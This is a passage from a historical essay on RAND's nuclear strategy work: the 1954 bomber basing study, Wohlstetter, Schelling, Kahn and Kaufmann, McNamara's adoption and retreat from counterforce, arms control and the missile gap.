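One possible remedy was to spread the bombers over more bases. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 bombers stand on 20 bases, ten to a base, and the enemy sends one weapon to each base. Each weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying its base and every bomber on it, so on average 200 × 0.2 = 40 bombers survive. If the same bombers stand on 50 bases, four to a base, the 20 weapons can hit only 20 bases. They destroy 20 × 0.8 × 4 = 64 bombers on average, and 136 survive.

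However, the country has to pay for the 30 extra bases. If each costs as much as two bombers, the same budget buys only 140 bombers, of which 68 per cent, or about 95, survive. That is still more than twice the original 40. If each base costs more than about 4.7 bombers, the country can afford fewer than 59 bombers and fewer than 40 survive, so the extra bases are not worth building.

The benefit also shrinks as the enemy builds more weapons. With 50 weapons the enemy can attack all 50 bases, and on average only 28 of the 140 bombers survive. Suppose instead that the country keeps its 200 bombers on 20 bases and has enough warning to get three-quarters of them into the air before the weapons arrive. At least 150 then escape, however many weapons the enemy has, provided they have somewhere to land afterwards. Warning also costs money.

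The real study was far more detailed but reached much the same conclusion. RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) had already examined the cost of dispersing a wing of B-36 heavy bombers. The 1954 report found that where bombers could evacuate in time, also dispersing them tended to cost more than it saved. Overseas, where evacuation was usually impossible, some extra protection was worth buying. Better radar, more interceptors, blast shelters and wider parking raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost of each one that survived by 35 per cent, though a larger Soviet attack could still overwhelm these defences.

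### The results

The final comparisons combined flight distance, air defences, supply and Soviet attacks on the bases. They gave the forward bases the improved defences, which made the comparison with the team's preferred system fairer. The table gives the three-year cost, in billions of dollars, of a B-47 force able to destroy the target list despite Soviet attacks of different sizes.

| Basing system | 30 Soviet bombs | 120 Soviet bombs | 240 Soviet bombs |
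|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ground refuelling | 22.4 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| Forward basing | 32.5 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Air refuelling | 40.1 | 45.9 | 63.7 |

Ground refuelling was cheapest at every level of attack. Forward basing was clearly cheaper than air refuelling under a small attack, but lost this advantage as the attack grew. Under the heaviest attack, it needed 3,020 spare B-47s to replace those destroyed on the ground, nearly twice the number in the entire planned force. The heaviest case somewhat disadvantaged forward basing, because the team assumed the Soviet Union could deliver two strikes for every one from the overseas bases. The 120-bomb case did not rely on that assumption, and ground refuelling was still about $20 billion cheaper than the next cheapest option.

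Intermediate bases also did badly. Soviet bombers could make fewer flights against them because they were farther away, but this gave much less protection against atomic bombs than against ordinary explosives, since one atomic bomb could wreck a base full of parked aircraft. Bombers in Labrador and Newfoundland would still get less warning than those deep inside the United States, and they would still need expensive tankers.

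The team then fixed the budget at $40 billion and calculated how many targets each system could destroy. Against a moderate Soviet attack, ground refuelling could destroy 501, forward basing 165 and air refuelling 88. The gaps were wider than in the cost table because large raids saturate air defences, so a force that can send more bombers at once loses a smaller share of them. The figure of 501 is best read as a measure of capacity, since the target lists in the fixed-mission comparisons had only 100 and 250 points.

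These calculations assumed that commanders knew their losses in advance and bought exactly the right reserves. When the team made Soviet forces stronger than the planners had expected, the number of targets destroyed fell from 88 to 13 with air refuelling and from 165 to 67 with forward basing. Ground refuelling lost about half its capacity but still destroyed about 260 targets. I would give this test more weight than any single dollar figure, because people in Washington knew so little about Soviet forces.

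### Could the enemy just bomb the refuelling bases?

Ground refuelling still relied on airfields abroad, which the Soviet Union could bomb even when no aircraft were there. But the team found that a lightly loaded B-47 could take off from 6,000 feet of runway in an emergency, so a single crater would often not close a base. With 60 refuelling bases, half of them with two runways, the Soviet Union would need about 300 very large bombs to have an 80 per cent chance of putting 35 of them out of action. That would use most of its expected 1956 stockpile and leave few bombs for attacking the bombers at home.

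Fallout seemed manageable for similar reasons. The team calculated that even after very heavy contamination, crews could return in less than two days for a two-hour stop if they accepted a limited dose of radiation. This depended on shelters keeping the base staff safe in the meantime, and the team acknowledged that the shelters then planned would not stop all the radiation.

Allies might also withdraw permission to use the bases. In the extreme case, if the United States lost every overseas refuelling base, its bombers would have to fly one-way missions, refuelling in the air on the way to the target and then heading for the nearest neutral country. The team calculated that the force bought for ground refuelling would still destroy 206 targets on the $40 billion budget, more than the force designed for air refuelling from the start. It thought the loss of every base unlikely and did not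 recommend one-way missions as normal practice.

A more serious limitation was that most of the campaigns were against Soviet industry, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave equally high priority to Soviet bomber bases and to slowing an invasion of western Europe. The report conceded that forward bases had some advantages against moving armies and in smaller wars fought with ordinary explosives, but argued that the Air Force could convert refuelling bases for such work if necessary. That is plausible for a war like the one in Korea, where the enemy had not attacked American bases with atomic weapons. It is less plausible for a sudden Soviet advance across Germany, which might leave no time to convert the bases.

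### What RAND recommended

The team recommended keeping the bombers on home bases well inside the American radar network and using overseas bases for short, irregular refuelling stops. Commanders should have more refuelling bases than they needed and vary which ones they used, so that an attacker could not count on finding bombers at any of them. Fuel tanks should be underground and spread out. This and other protection would cost about $10 million per base.

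The changes at home were cheaper and in some ways more original. Strategic Air Command planned to evacuate its bombers by sending them overseas to war, and crews were supposed to load a month's equipment first if time allowed. Wohlstetter's team wanted to move the aircraft to safety first, as a separate step. Radar operators would continuously count unidentified aircraft, and an unusual number would automatically trigger evacuation. The team wanted the trigger to be sensitive enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year, because a false alarm would provide useful practice, while a missed attack could destroy the force.

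The team criticized the plan but wanted to keep much of what the Air Force had already built or negotiated. Its preferred system used most of the planned overseas sites, roughly the planned number of bombers and somewhat fewer tankers. RAND's anniversary volume is partly wrong to say that rebasing would have meant relying more on long-range bombers and tanker aircraft. The 1954 report rejected complete dependence on tankers as far too expensive, and recommended home basing for the medium-range B-47 because refuelling on the ground could extend its range.

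### The briefings and what changed

The team spent much of its effort on getting the Air Force to listen. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a follow-up report, says that the study began in the summer of 1951 and sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. The team finished the main work in 1953 and gave extensive briefings on it to the Air Staff in Washington and to various commands. Another RAND group had separately confirmed the danger to bombers at home, and its leader, R. L. Belzer, helped with the presentations. The full documentation followed in April 1954.

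Many officers disliked the conclusions, and the analysts made some enemies by pressing their case so hard. But the Air Staff took the study seriously and set up a committee to examine it. The committee reported on 1 September 1953. By early 1954 the Air Force had begun to change its plans. Instead of sending every wing of medium bombers to fight from overseas, it planned to have some operate from the United States and refuel abroad, much as the team had recommended.

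How much of this was RAND's doing is disputed. RAND's anniversary volume credits the study with shaking the foundations of nuclear deterrence policy by shifting attention from a first strike to a second. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, quotes the political scientist Richard Rosecrance's judgment that probably no civilian strategic analyst had more influence in the nuclear age than Wohlstetter. Neither book is neutral, since RAND was celebrating its own history and the contributors to the collection include Rowen, one of the study's four authors, and other former colleagues.

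The study very likely made some difference. The Air Force changed its plans within months of the briefings, in the direction the team had urged. Vandenberg's request and the committee also show that senior officers were paying attention.

There is good reason to doubt that RAND's study was the only cause of the Air Force's changes, or even the main one. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. The Air Force had already planned for its heavy bombers to keep their home bases in wartime and stop overseas mostly to refuel, so it did not need RAND to suggest the idea. Other analysts were also finding the same weakness. RAND's 1956 report lists an Air Defense Command study from February 1953 and an Air Force study from December 1954 among those that concluded a feasible attack on the bombers would be devastating.

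I suspect RAND hastened a change the Air Force would eventually have made for its B-47s, and gave the change's supporters inside the service better arguments. Air Staff papers from before the briefings could settle much of this. RAND deserves less credit if officers were already proposing home bases for the B-47 in 1951 or 1952 than if they took up the idea only after hearing Wohlstetter's figures.

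The change was incomplete. In 1956 RAND found that the bomber force still gave an attacker only a few, poorly protected targets to hit, that its warning system had large holes and that it reacted too slowly. Official war games had hidden the problem by assuming enough warning, which made it appear that the United States could retaliate. RAND's report recommended about fifty measures, costing roughly 5 per cent of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defence. Less than $60 million was needed at once, for the items that would take longest to prepare.

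Missiles were also about to undermine the original solution. In February 1954, two months before the full basing report appeared, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the report's defences would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build one by the end of the decade. By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters for the bombers, reasoning that early missiles would often miss by enough for a shelter to survive. Two years later Wohlstetter made the wider argument publicly in an essay, "The Delicate Balance of Terror".

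## RAND's ideas on deterrence and escalation, and how they reached policy

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons a country would have left after a surprise attack. By then most Western writers on defence believed that deterrence took care of itself, because both sides had the bomb and so neither would dare to attack. Wohlstetter counted Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and the leaders of both American parties among the believers, and argued that they were confusing the weapons a country owns with those that would survive.

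The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand a nuclear explosion as long as they were outside its crater, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving a Soviet attack.

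### Six obstacles to striking back

Wohlstetter listed six obstacles a retaliating force must overcome. It must run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. It must then survive an attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities.

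The losses multiply, so a single weakness can ruin an otherwise excellent weapon. If 95 per cent of a missile force gets past each of four wartime obstacles but only 10 per cent gets past the fifth, about 8 per cent of the force gets past all five. If 80 per cent gets past each obstacle, about four times as many missiles get through.

No weapon then in sight did well at all six. Polaris submarines would be hard to find, but an attacker might jam their radio links or destroy the headquarters that gave them orders. Their warheads were also small. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had strong blast shelters, and possibly more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock. Adding bomber bases would not solve the problem either, because a Soviet missile costing perhaps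 $16 million might destroy a squadron worth half a billion dollars.

"The Delicate Balance of Terror" is weakest on Soviet motives. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he could imagine a crisis, such as a revolt spreading through Eastern Europe, in which attacking looked less dangerous than waiting. He did not think uncertainty would hold Soviet planners back, since an attacker can choose when to strike. But no country had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, so a Soviet general promising success would have had to admit that the plan was untested. The Soviet missile force also grew much more slowly than Wohlstetter had feared.

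Wohlstetter objected to the American plan to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. He argued that they would sit close to a huge Soviet force, that crews could not keep them fuelled for long, and that two governments might have to agree before anyone fired them. The United States deployed them anyway in Britain, Italy and Turkey, partly to reassure its allies, which Wohlstetter accepted was necessary.

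The Air Force did adopt his *fail-safe* procedure, which RAND had recommended in 1956. Bombers would take off on an uncertain warning, fly to a set point and turn back unless they received an order to continue. If they were instead told to continue unless recalled, one broken radio could start a war. The other side could still misread the flights. Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, recounts that when the head of Strategic Air Command explained the procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles immediately asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own. That same month Gromyko, by then foreign minister, described two bomber fleets sighting each other over the Arctic and each concluding that the other side had started a war.

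### How fear of an attack can cause one

Thomas Schelling, a Yale economist, had spent a summer as a consultant at RAND, which published his paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into war. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

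Schelling put the problem into a table. The first number in each cell is what our side gets, and the second is what the other side gets.

| | They wait | They attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| **We wait** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **We attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both, so two sensible governments that understood the table would wait. Schelling then supposed that each side has some known chance of attacking even when it has decided not to, for example through madness or a mechanical failure. Here that chance is *p* for both sides.

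If both sides decide to wait but each has a probability *p* of attacking by mistake, peace survives with probability (1 − *p*)². The cases in which only one side attacks by mistake cancel out on average, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)² to each side. Attacking gains 0.5 if the other side does not also attack by mistake, so it is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is therefore worth more than attacking when *p* is below 0.5, and less when *p* is above 0.5. For example, when *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. When *p* is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

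More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, both sides wait only while *p* is below 1 − *h*. At *h* = 0.9, a chance of accident above 10 per cent is enough to start a war that nobody wanted. The mathematical case for protecting retaliatory forces is that protection lowers *h*, so both sides will still wait at higher levels of suspicion and accident risk.

In this table, small fears do not reinforce each other and grow, although Schelling had expected them to. The original chance of accident is the only danger below the limit, and above it both sides attack at once. He got a gradual build-up only when he added imperfect warning systems. A government that fears attack can make its alarm more sensitive so that it misses fewer real attacks, but the extra false alarms make it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side sees this and makes its own alarm more sensitive.

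To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and raises that chance by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 2 per cent, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 10 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, the danger keeps growing. Schelling found that both sides would usually be safer with less sensitive alarms, and that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

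The argument shows the direction of such effects more clearly than their size. Nobody could measure *h* or *p* for the Soviet Union, and the table is calculated as if both governments knew both values. A government that overestimates its rival's chance of attacking by mistake could strike even when the true chance is well below the limit.

### Threats, bargaining and Kahn's ladder

Governments try to avoid war, as in the table, but they also use the risk of it to get their way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that most conflicts are essentially bargaining, because each side's result depends on what the other chooses and both want to avoid ruin. He gave the example of a workers' strike, which may succeed without ever taking place.

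A threat works only if the other side believes it, and it is hard to believe a threat that would also be a disaster for the side carrying it out. One solution is *commitment*, which means making it very damaging or impossible to back down later. A country can station troops across an invader's path as a "trip wire", or stake its reputation publicly, as the United States did when Congress passed the Formosa Resolution on the defence of Taiwan. A threat also needs an implied promise to hold back if the other side complies. Otherwise the other side has no reason to comply, and may as well strike first.

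Schelling's other solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 units of value in a general war, and that an ally's territory is worth 50 to the United States and 15 to the Soviet Union. A threat to answer an invasion with general war is not believable, since no sensible president would lose 1,000 to save 50. But suppose the United States fights a limited battle that has a 2 per cent chance of escalating into general war. Each side's expected loss is then 20, which is less than the 50 the United States would keep but more than the 15 the Soviet Union would gain. Schelling thought this explained why modest forces in Europe could deter an invasion that they could not stop. By the same reasoning, an aggressor has the advantage whenever it cares more about the territory than the defender does.

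Herman Kahn tried to work out what might happen after such a battle began. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. His most famous invention was an imaginary "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy crossed some line. It was frightening but not controllable, because nobody could stop it after a mistake.

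Kahn's *escalation ladder*, set out in full in *On Escalation* (1965), was also meant to keep war under control. It had 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. The first use of nuclear weapons comes about a third of the way up. At any rung a government can match its opponent, climb higher or stop, and it can win a concession if the opponent expects to do worse on the next rung. Kahn paid particular attention to obvious thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, because enemies who cannot talk may still both notice them. Wohlstetter had likewise thought it important to find some breaks between limited and general war, so that one would not lead too smoothly into the other.

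Kahn's escalation ladder is useful for showing the many choices between surrender and total war. It is less convincing as a forecast, because both governments would have to see roughly the same rungs and keep control of their forces while under attack. William Kaufmann, a political scientist who later joined RAND, warned in 1956 that attitudes based on pre-war calculations can change very quickly once fighting starts. In *Promise and Power*, her biography of Robert McNamara, Deborah Shapley finds ideas like Kahn's about controlled escalation in the bombing of North Vietnam, which McNamara helped design as secretary of defence.

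### Kaufmann's case for sparing cities

Kaufmann came to public attention by attacking *massive retaliation*, the policy that Dulles announced in January 1954. It relied less on local defence and more on the threat of an overwhelming response. Kaufmann replied that a deterrent threat has to persuade the enemy that the United States can carry it out, that the damage would outweigh the enemy's gains, and that the United States really would carry it out. The United States had just fought in Korea without using nuclear weapons, so he doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use them over a similar war. He wanted stronger conventional forces, and thought "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than one nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union.

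At RAND, Kaufmann worked on what the United States should do if deterrence failed and a nuclear war began. If it answered an attack by destroying every Soviet city, Soviet leaders would have nothing left to protect and every reason to destroy American cities with their remaining weapons. Kaufmann proposed hitting bomber bases and missile sites first, while keeping a protected reserve aimed at Soviet cities. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities, and both sides might stop fighting. This form of counterforce became known as the "no cities" strategy.

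The plan required considerable restraint from people in the middle of a nuclear war. The Soviet Union also had to recognize that the Americans were sparing its cities, even though many military targets were nearby. Leaders in Moscow and Washington had to survive and keep in touch with their forces, or nobody could order a halt.

Kaufmann's plan also conflicted with Schelling's argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a weapon able to hurt only people is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by firing it first. The plan needed weapons that could strike the other side's forces, which carried the usual counterforce risk that the other side might fire early.

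In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) argued against *minimum deterrence*, the view, popular in the Navy and Army, that the ability to kill perhaps ten million Russians was enough to deter the Soviet Union and that a small force could do it. They thought ten million too few to deter a Soviet government that feared an American attack. They wanted plans for striking either cities or military targets, depending on how a war began, as well as command posts and communications that could work for days under attack, and coded locks on nuclear weapons. But they agreed with the advocates of minimum deterrence that retaliation should be controlled, with some weapons held in reserve to help end the war.

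### RAND in McNamara's Pentagon

McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company in January 1961, with more legal power than most of his predecessors. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* credits a 1958 law, passed under Eisenhower, with opening the way for McNamara's reforms. He hired several people from RAND. Charles Hitch, the head of its economics department, became comptroller, and Alain Enthoven ran systems analysis under him. Henry Rowen went to the Pentagon's international security office, and Kaufmann became a consultant.

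Hitch's main reform was *programme budgeting*. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had each drawn up a budget by categories such as salaries, construction and equipment, so it was hard to see what the country was paying to deter the Soviet Union. Hitch grouped spending by purpose and projected the costs several years ahead. The Navy's Polaris submarines now appeared beside the Air Force's missiles and bombers, and McNamara could ask which of them would destroy a given set of targets most cheaply after a Soviet attack. RAND had been making such comparisons for the Air Force since Paxson's bomber study, but now McNamara could use them to decide what each service received.

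McNamara heard two opposing briefings on nuclear strategy in his first three weeks in office. On 26 January a Pentagon study group presented a report, WSEG-50. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the report found that counterforce probably could not keep damage to the United States within acceptable limits, even if the United States struck first. Shapley adds that the briefing described 200 Polaris missiles as enough to deter the Soviet Union for good. According to Weapons and Warfare, Hitch and Enthoven arranged the talk on 10 February in which Kaufmann presented the case for counterforce.

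McNamara initially sided with Kaufmann. He had recently visited Strategic Air Command, whose war plan would have killed enormous numbers of people in Eastern Europe and China as well as the Soviet Union, and he left wanting an alternative. Shapley thinks RAND's style also appealed to him because its detached language helped him control his fear of nuclear war.

RAND's people also reached policymakers by other routes. On 21 February Wohlstetter discussed the safety and stability of nuclear weapons with Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and two others, in a top-secret conversation recorded in the State Department's *List of Documents* for the period. In May officials in the international security office drafted a paper on basic national security policy. The White House liked its emphasis on "flexible response", which meant answering a Soviet provocation without nuclear weapons at first,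 but thought it did not deal properly with the problems of counterforce. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* reports that the paper was dropped after McNamara decided that finishing it was not worth six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon.

### The 1962 speeches and the retreat from counterforce

McNamara explained the new strategy, which drew on ideas from RAND, to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens in May 1962. Kaufmann helped to write the speech. In June McNamara gave a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, saying that if the Soviet Union attacked the alliance, the main American aim should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population".

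The policy did not last long in that form. McNamara's speech caused a furor because the public feared that a limited nuclear war would be easier to start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's introduction to extracts from it (*McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, 2011). Allies had reason to worry too, since a war confined to military targets could still destroy much of Europe. Soviet planners could reasonably suspect that a country advertising its ability to destroy their missiles intended to strike first.

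Counterforce also set no limit on the size of the American arsenal. Every new Soviet missile was another target and so a reason to buy more American missiles, which suited the Air Force. Some commanders wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000 and needed an argument for stopping there.

Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, to compare every available means of limiting damage to the United States, from missiles aimed at Soviet forces to fallout shelters. The main conclusion, Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), was that offensive weapons dominated the balance between the two countries. If the Soviet Union can add a warhead for less than the United States spends to stop one, extra American spending on protection achieves little once the Soviet Union responds. WSEG-50 had reached a similar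 conclusion about counterforce in McNamara's first week.

McNamara turned to *assured destruction*, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack. By the late 1960s he defined this as killing a fifth to a quarter of its population, about 50 to 60 million people, and destroying half its industry. This standard was much closer to what Wohlstetter and Rowen had wanted than to minimum deterrence. McNamara had dropped RAND's advice on what to target but kept most of its advice on how strong a retaliatory force had to be.

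McNamara did not entirely give up the idea of restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a digest of his statements, has a section on "withholding as a bargaining lever", and military planners continued to prepare for wars short of all-out attack. His statements to Congress about assured destruction were largely a rule for deciding how much to buy, and they are a poor guide to where the missiles were aimed.

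### Did the strategists change policy?

The historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that officials usually made their choices for political reasons and used the strategists' ideas to explain or justify them. McNamara gave up the "no cities" strategy soon after it became politically and financially awkward, which supports Kuklick's view. The timing of changes at Strategic Air Command also supports it. By October 1957 its commander was already putting up to a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert, before a presidential panel had finished recommending a faster response.

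Kuklick's argument works less well for the procedures and machinery of nuclear forces. No politician had much to gain from fail-safe, and RAND described it in writing before the Air Force adopted it. Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, three years after Wohlstetter and Rowen suggested such devices, though others had proposed them too. McNamara evidently felt indebted to Wohlstetter. Zarate and Sokolski report that in 1965 McNamara gave him the Defense Department's highest honour, which had never before gone to anyone outside the Pentagon.

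The journalist Fred Kaplan accepted that the strategists had mattered, and their influence worried him. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) he criticised them for building elaborate calculations about a nuclear exchange on very little data. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that draws on Kaufmann's papers, defends Kaufmann against this charge. Kaufmann worked for seven defence secretaries and wrote many of their speeches, but Li finds that he never really believed in the nuclear wars he helped to plan and preferred to spend the money on conventional forces. This makes Kaufmann look more sensible than the theorists Kaplan criticised, but it also raises the question of why he gave McNamara such a confident briefing.

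### How much of this came from RAND?

Several of the ideas associated with RAND were also developed elsewhere, though its admirers sometimes write as if it had invented nuclear strategy. Brodie set out the case for a protected retaliatory force at Yale in 1946, and the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, quoted in Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (1981), had called unlimited atomic war "mutually suicidal". Kaufmann studied and taught at Yale alongside Brodie, and wrote his attack on massive retaliation before he went to RAND. Brodie found it so similar to his own work on limited war that he accused Kaufmann of plagiarism, although their essays had come out at about the same time. Even the idea of holding back a reserve to end a war was current among the advocates of minimum deterrence, whom RAND was trying to refute.

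Schelling's ideas are harder to credit to RAND. RAND invited him because of articles on bargaining he had already published while at Yale, and he moved to Harvard soon afterwards. Freedman called him "the exemplary formal strategist" and saw game theory, RAND's speciality, as the model for formal strategy. Schelling disagreed, and said he had done the work the Nobel committee praised most before he knew any game theory. Benjamin Wilson traces his model of surprise attack to his training in the 1940s as a Keynesian economist, when he studied how one person's spending becomes another's income and leads to further spending. The same arithmetic applies to the two alarm systems, where each side's fear adds to the other's.

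Wilson concludes that Wohlstetter and others attached Schelling's idea of stability to policies they had already chosen. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks the idea grew fairly naturally out of earlier worries about vulnerable forces. Wilson is persuasive about the mathematics, but the underlying worry was older. Brodie noticed in 1946 that each side in a nuclear war would fear losing its bombs if it waited. In 1956, a scientist writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* developed a theory of deterrence that Schelling singled out for praise. Trachtenberg is probably right that somebody would have reached the idea without Keynes, though perhaps not in a form that could show when fear levels off and when it keeps growing.

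RAND's own contribution was to bring such people together and give them classified information and data. Schelling complained in 1960 that the armed forces, unlike doctors or economists, had no real counterpart in the universities, where research on deterrence was thinner than research on smog. Outsiders could also make serious mistakes because they lacked secret information. In 1956 Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had done military research during the Second World War, thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. His calculations were badly wrong because the fact that it was possible was still secret.

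### Arms control

The other large claim for RAND is that its ideas made arms control possible. Before the late 1950s, most proposals aimed to reduce the number of weapons, ideally to zero. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) noted a widespread change in this aim over the previous year or so, which he attributed largely to governments' attention to surprise attack. If a protected force makes both sides safer, a country can gain from its enemy's security, and Schelling described military cooperation with an enemy as a way to improve one's own defences.

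This reasoning could lead to conclusions that disarmers disliked. If each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, an attacker who wants to leave its victim with no more than 100 missiles needs about 200 when the victim has 200, 800 when it has 400, and 2,400 when it has 800. A treaty with a high ceiling is therefore harder to cheat on than one with a low ceiling. Wohlstetter agreed that the better protected the forces were, the less an agreement had to depend on inspection. He also criticised Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection, arguing that no camera at 40,000 feet can show what the men in a missile bunker intend to do.

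People around Harvard and MIT did much of the work of turning these ideas into an arms control programme. Schelling wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with his Harvard colleague Morton Halperin. Donald Brennan of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory edited the issue of the journal *Daedalus* that carried Schelling's 1960 essay. Wiesner, who also wrote for that issue, had come to the White House from MIT.

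The early results were modest. Wohlstetter advised the American delegation at a 1958 conference on surprise attack in Geneva, which ended without an agreement. The test ban treaty of 1963 owed more to public alarm about fallout and to the Cuban missile crisis than to any theory of stability. The strongest evidence that the strategists influenced policy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both governments agreed to leave their cities almost undefended so that each could still retaliate. That agreement is hard to explain without something like Schelling's argument. But it depended at least as much on satellites that could count missiles and on the Soviet Union having caught up enough to bargain as an equal.

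RAND's alumni disagreed about that treaty's central idea. Wohlstetter argued publicly in 1969 for defending American missiles with anti-missile weapons, and spent part of the 1970s attacking the arms controllers' belief that Soviet weapons programmes simply reacted to American ones. The military historian Michael Howard thought Wohlstetter did a great deal of good by exposing wishful thinking, but also remembered "a distinct whiff of burning in the air".

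## Where RAND's analysis failed and its independence weakened

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Newspapers and politicians called this the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. RAND's strategists preferred the term "deterrence gap" because they thought American bombers were so exposed that even a fairly small Soviet missile force could destroy most of them on the ground. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for its first intercontinental missile.

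### The missile gap

RAND's 1956 report on protecting the bombers modelled a Soviet attack in 1961 with 250 missiles. RAND assumed that fewer than half of them would work and that half of those would land more than five nautical miles from their targets. It still expected damage to about 70 per cent of American bombers and tankers. The report described its estimates of Soviet capabilities as "reasonable-to-low".

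*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints Fred Kaplan's account of where such estimates came from. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, and the official forecast soon reached 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 to attack the United States properly.

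CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the Bisons. The last digits were always between 0 and 4, which suggested that the factory was making aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed at about the time of Sputnik. In November 1957 a new official estimate predicted 500 Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962. Kaplan concludes that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

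By February 1960 the intelligence agencies openly disagreed. The Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50. Almost nobody at RAND knew this, because the CIA had stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. From then on RAND relied on the Air Force's figures.

RAND's analysts allowed for error by using *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the main assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. They tried attacks with 150 and 250 missiles in place of 500, but a rough calculation shows that even these smaller numbers gave alarming results. Suppose the bombers stand on 50 bases, half the Soviet missiles work, and each working missile has a 40 per cent chance of damaging the aircraft at its target, which was RAND's figure. Each missile fired then has a 20 per cent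 chance of success. An attack with 250 missiles, or five per base, damages 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, of the bombers, and one with 150 damages 49 per cent. With the Army and Navy's figure of 50 missiles, the attack damages 20 per cent, and with four it damages less than 2 per cent.

American satellites settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy flights had. A September 1961 intelligence estimate, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviets had deployed their first-generation missile at only four launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and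 Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union never had more intercontinental missiles deployed than the United States during the supposed gap.

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst then working in the Pentagon, learned the new figure from officials who should not have told him. He told The Real News that he could not pass it on to RAND because everyone involved would have lost access to secrets. His colleagues had regarded the low Army and Navy estimates as close to treason. Ellsberg came to think the new figure invalidated almost every classified study he had read or worked on.

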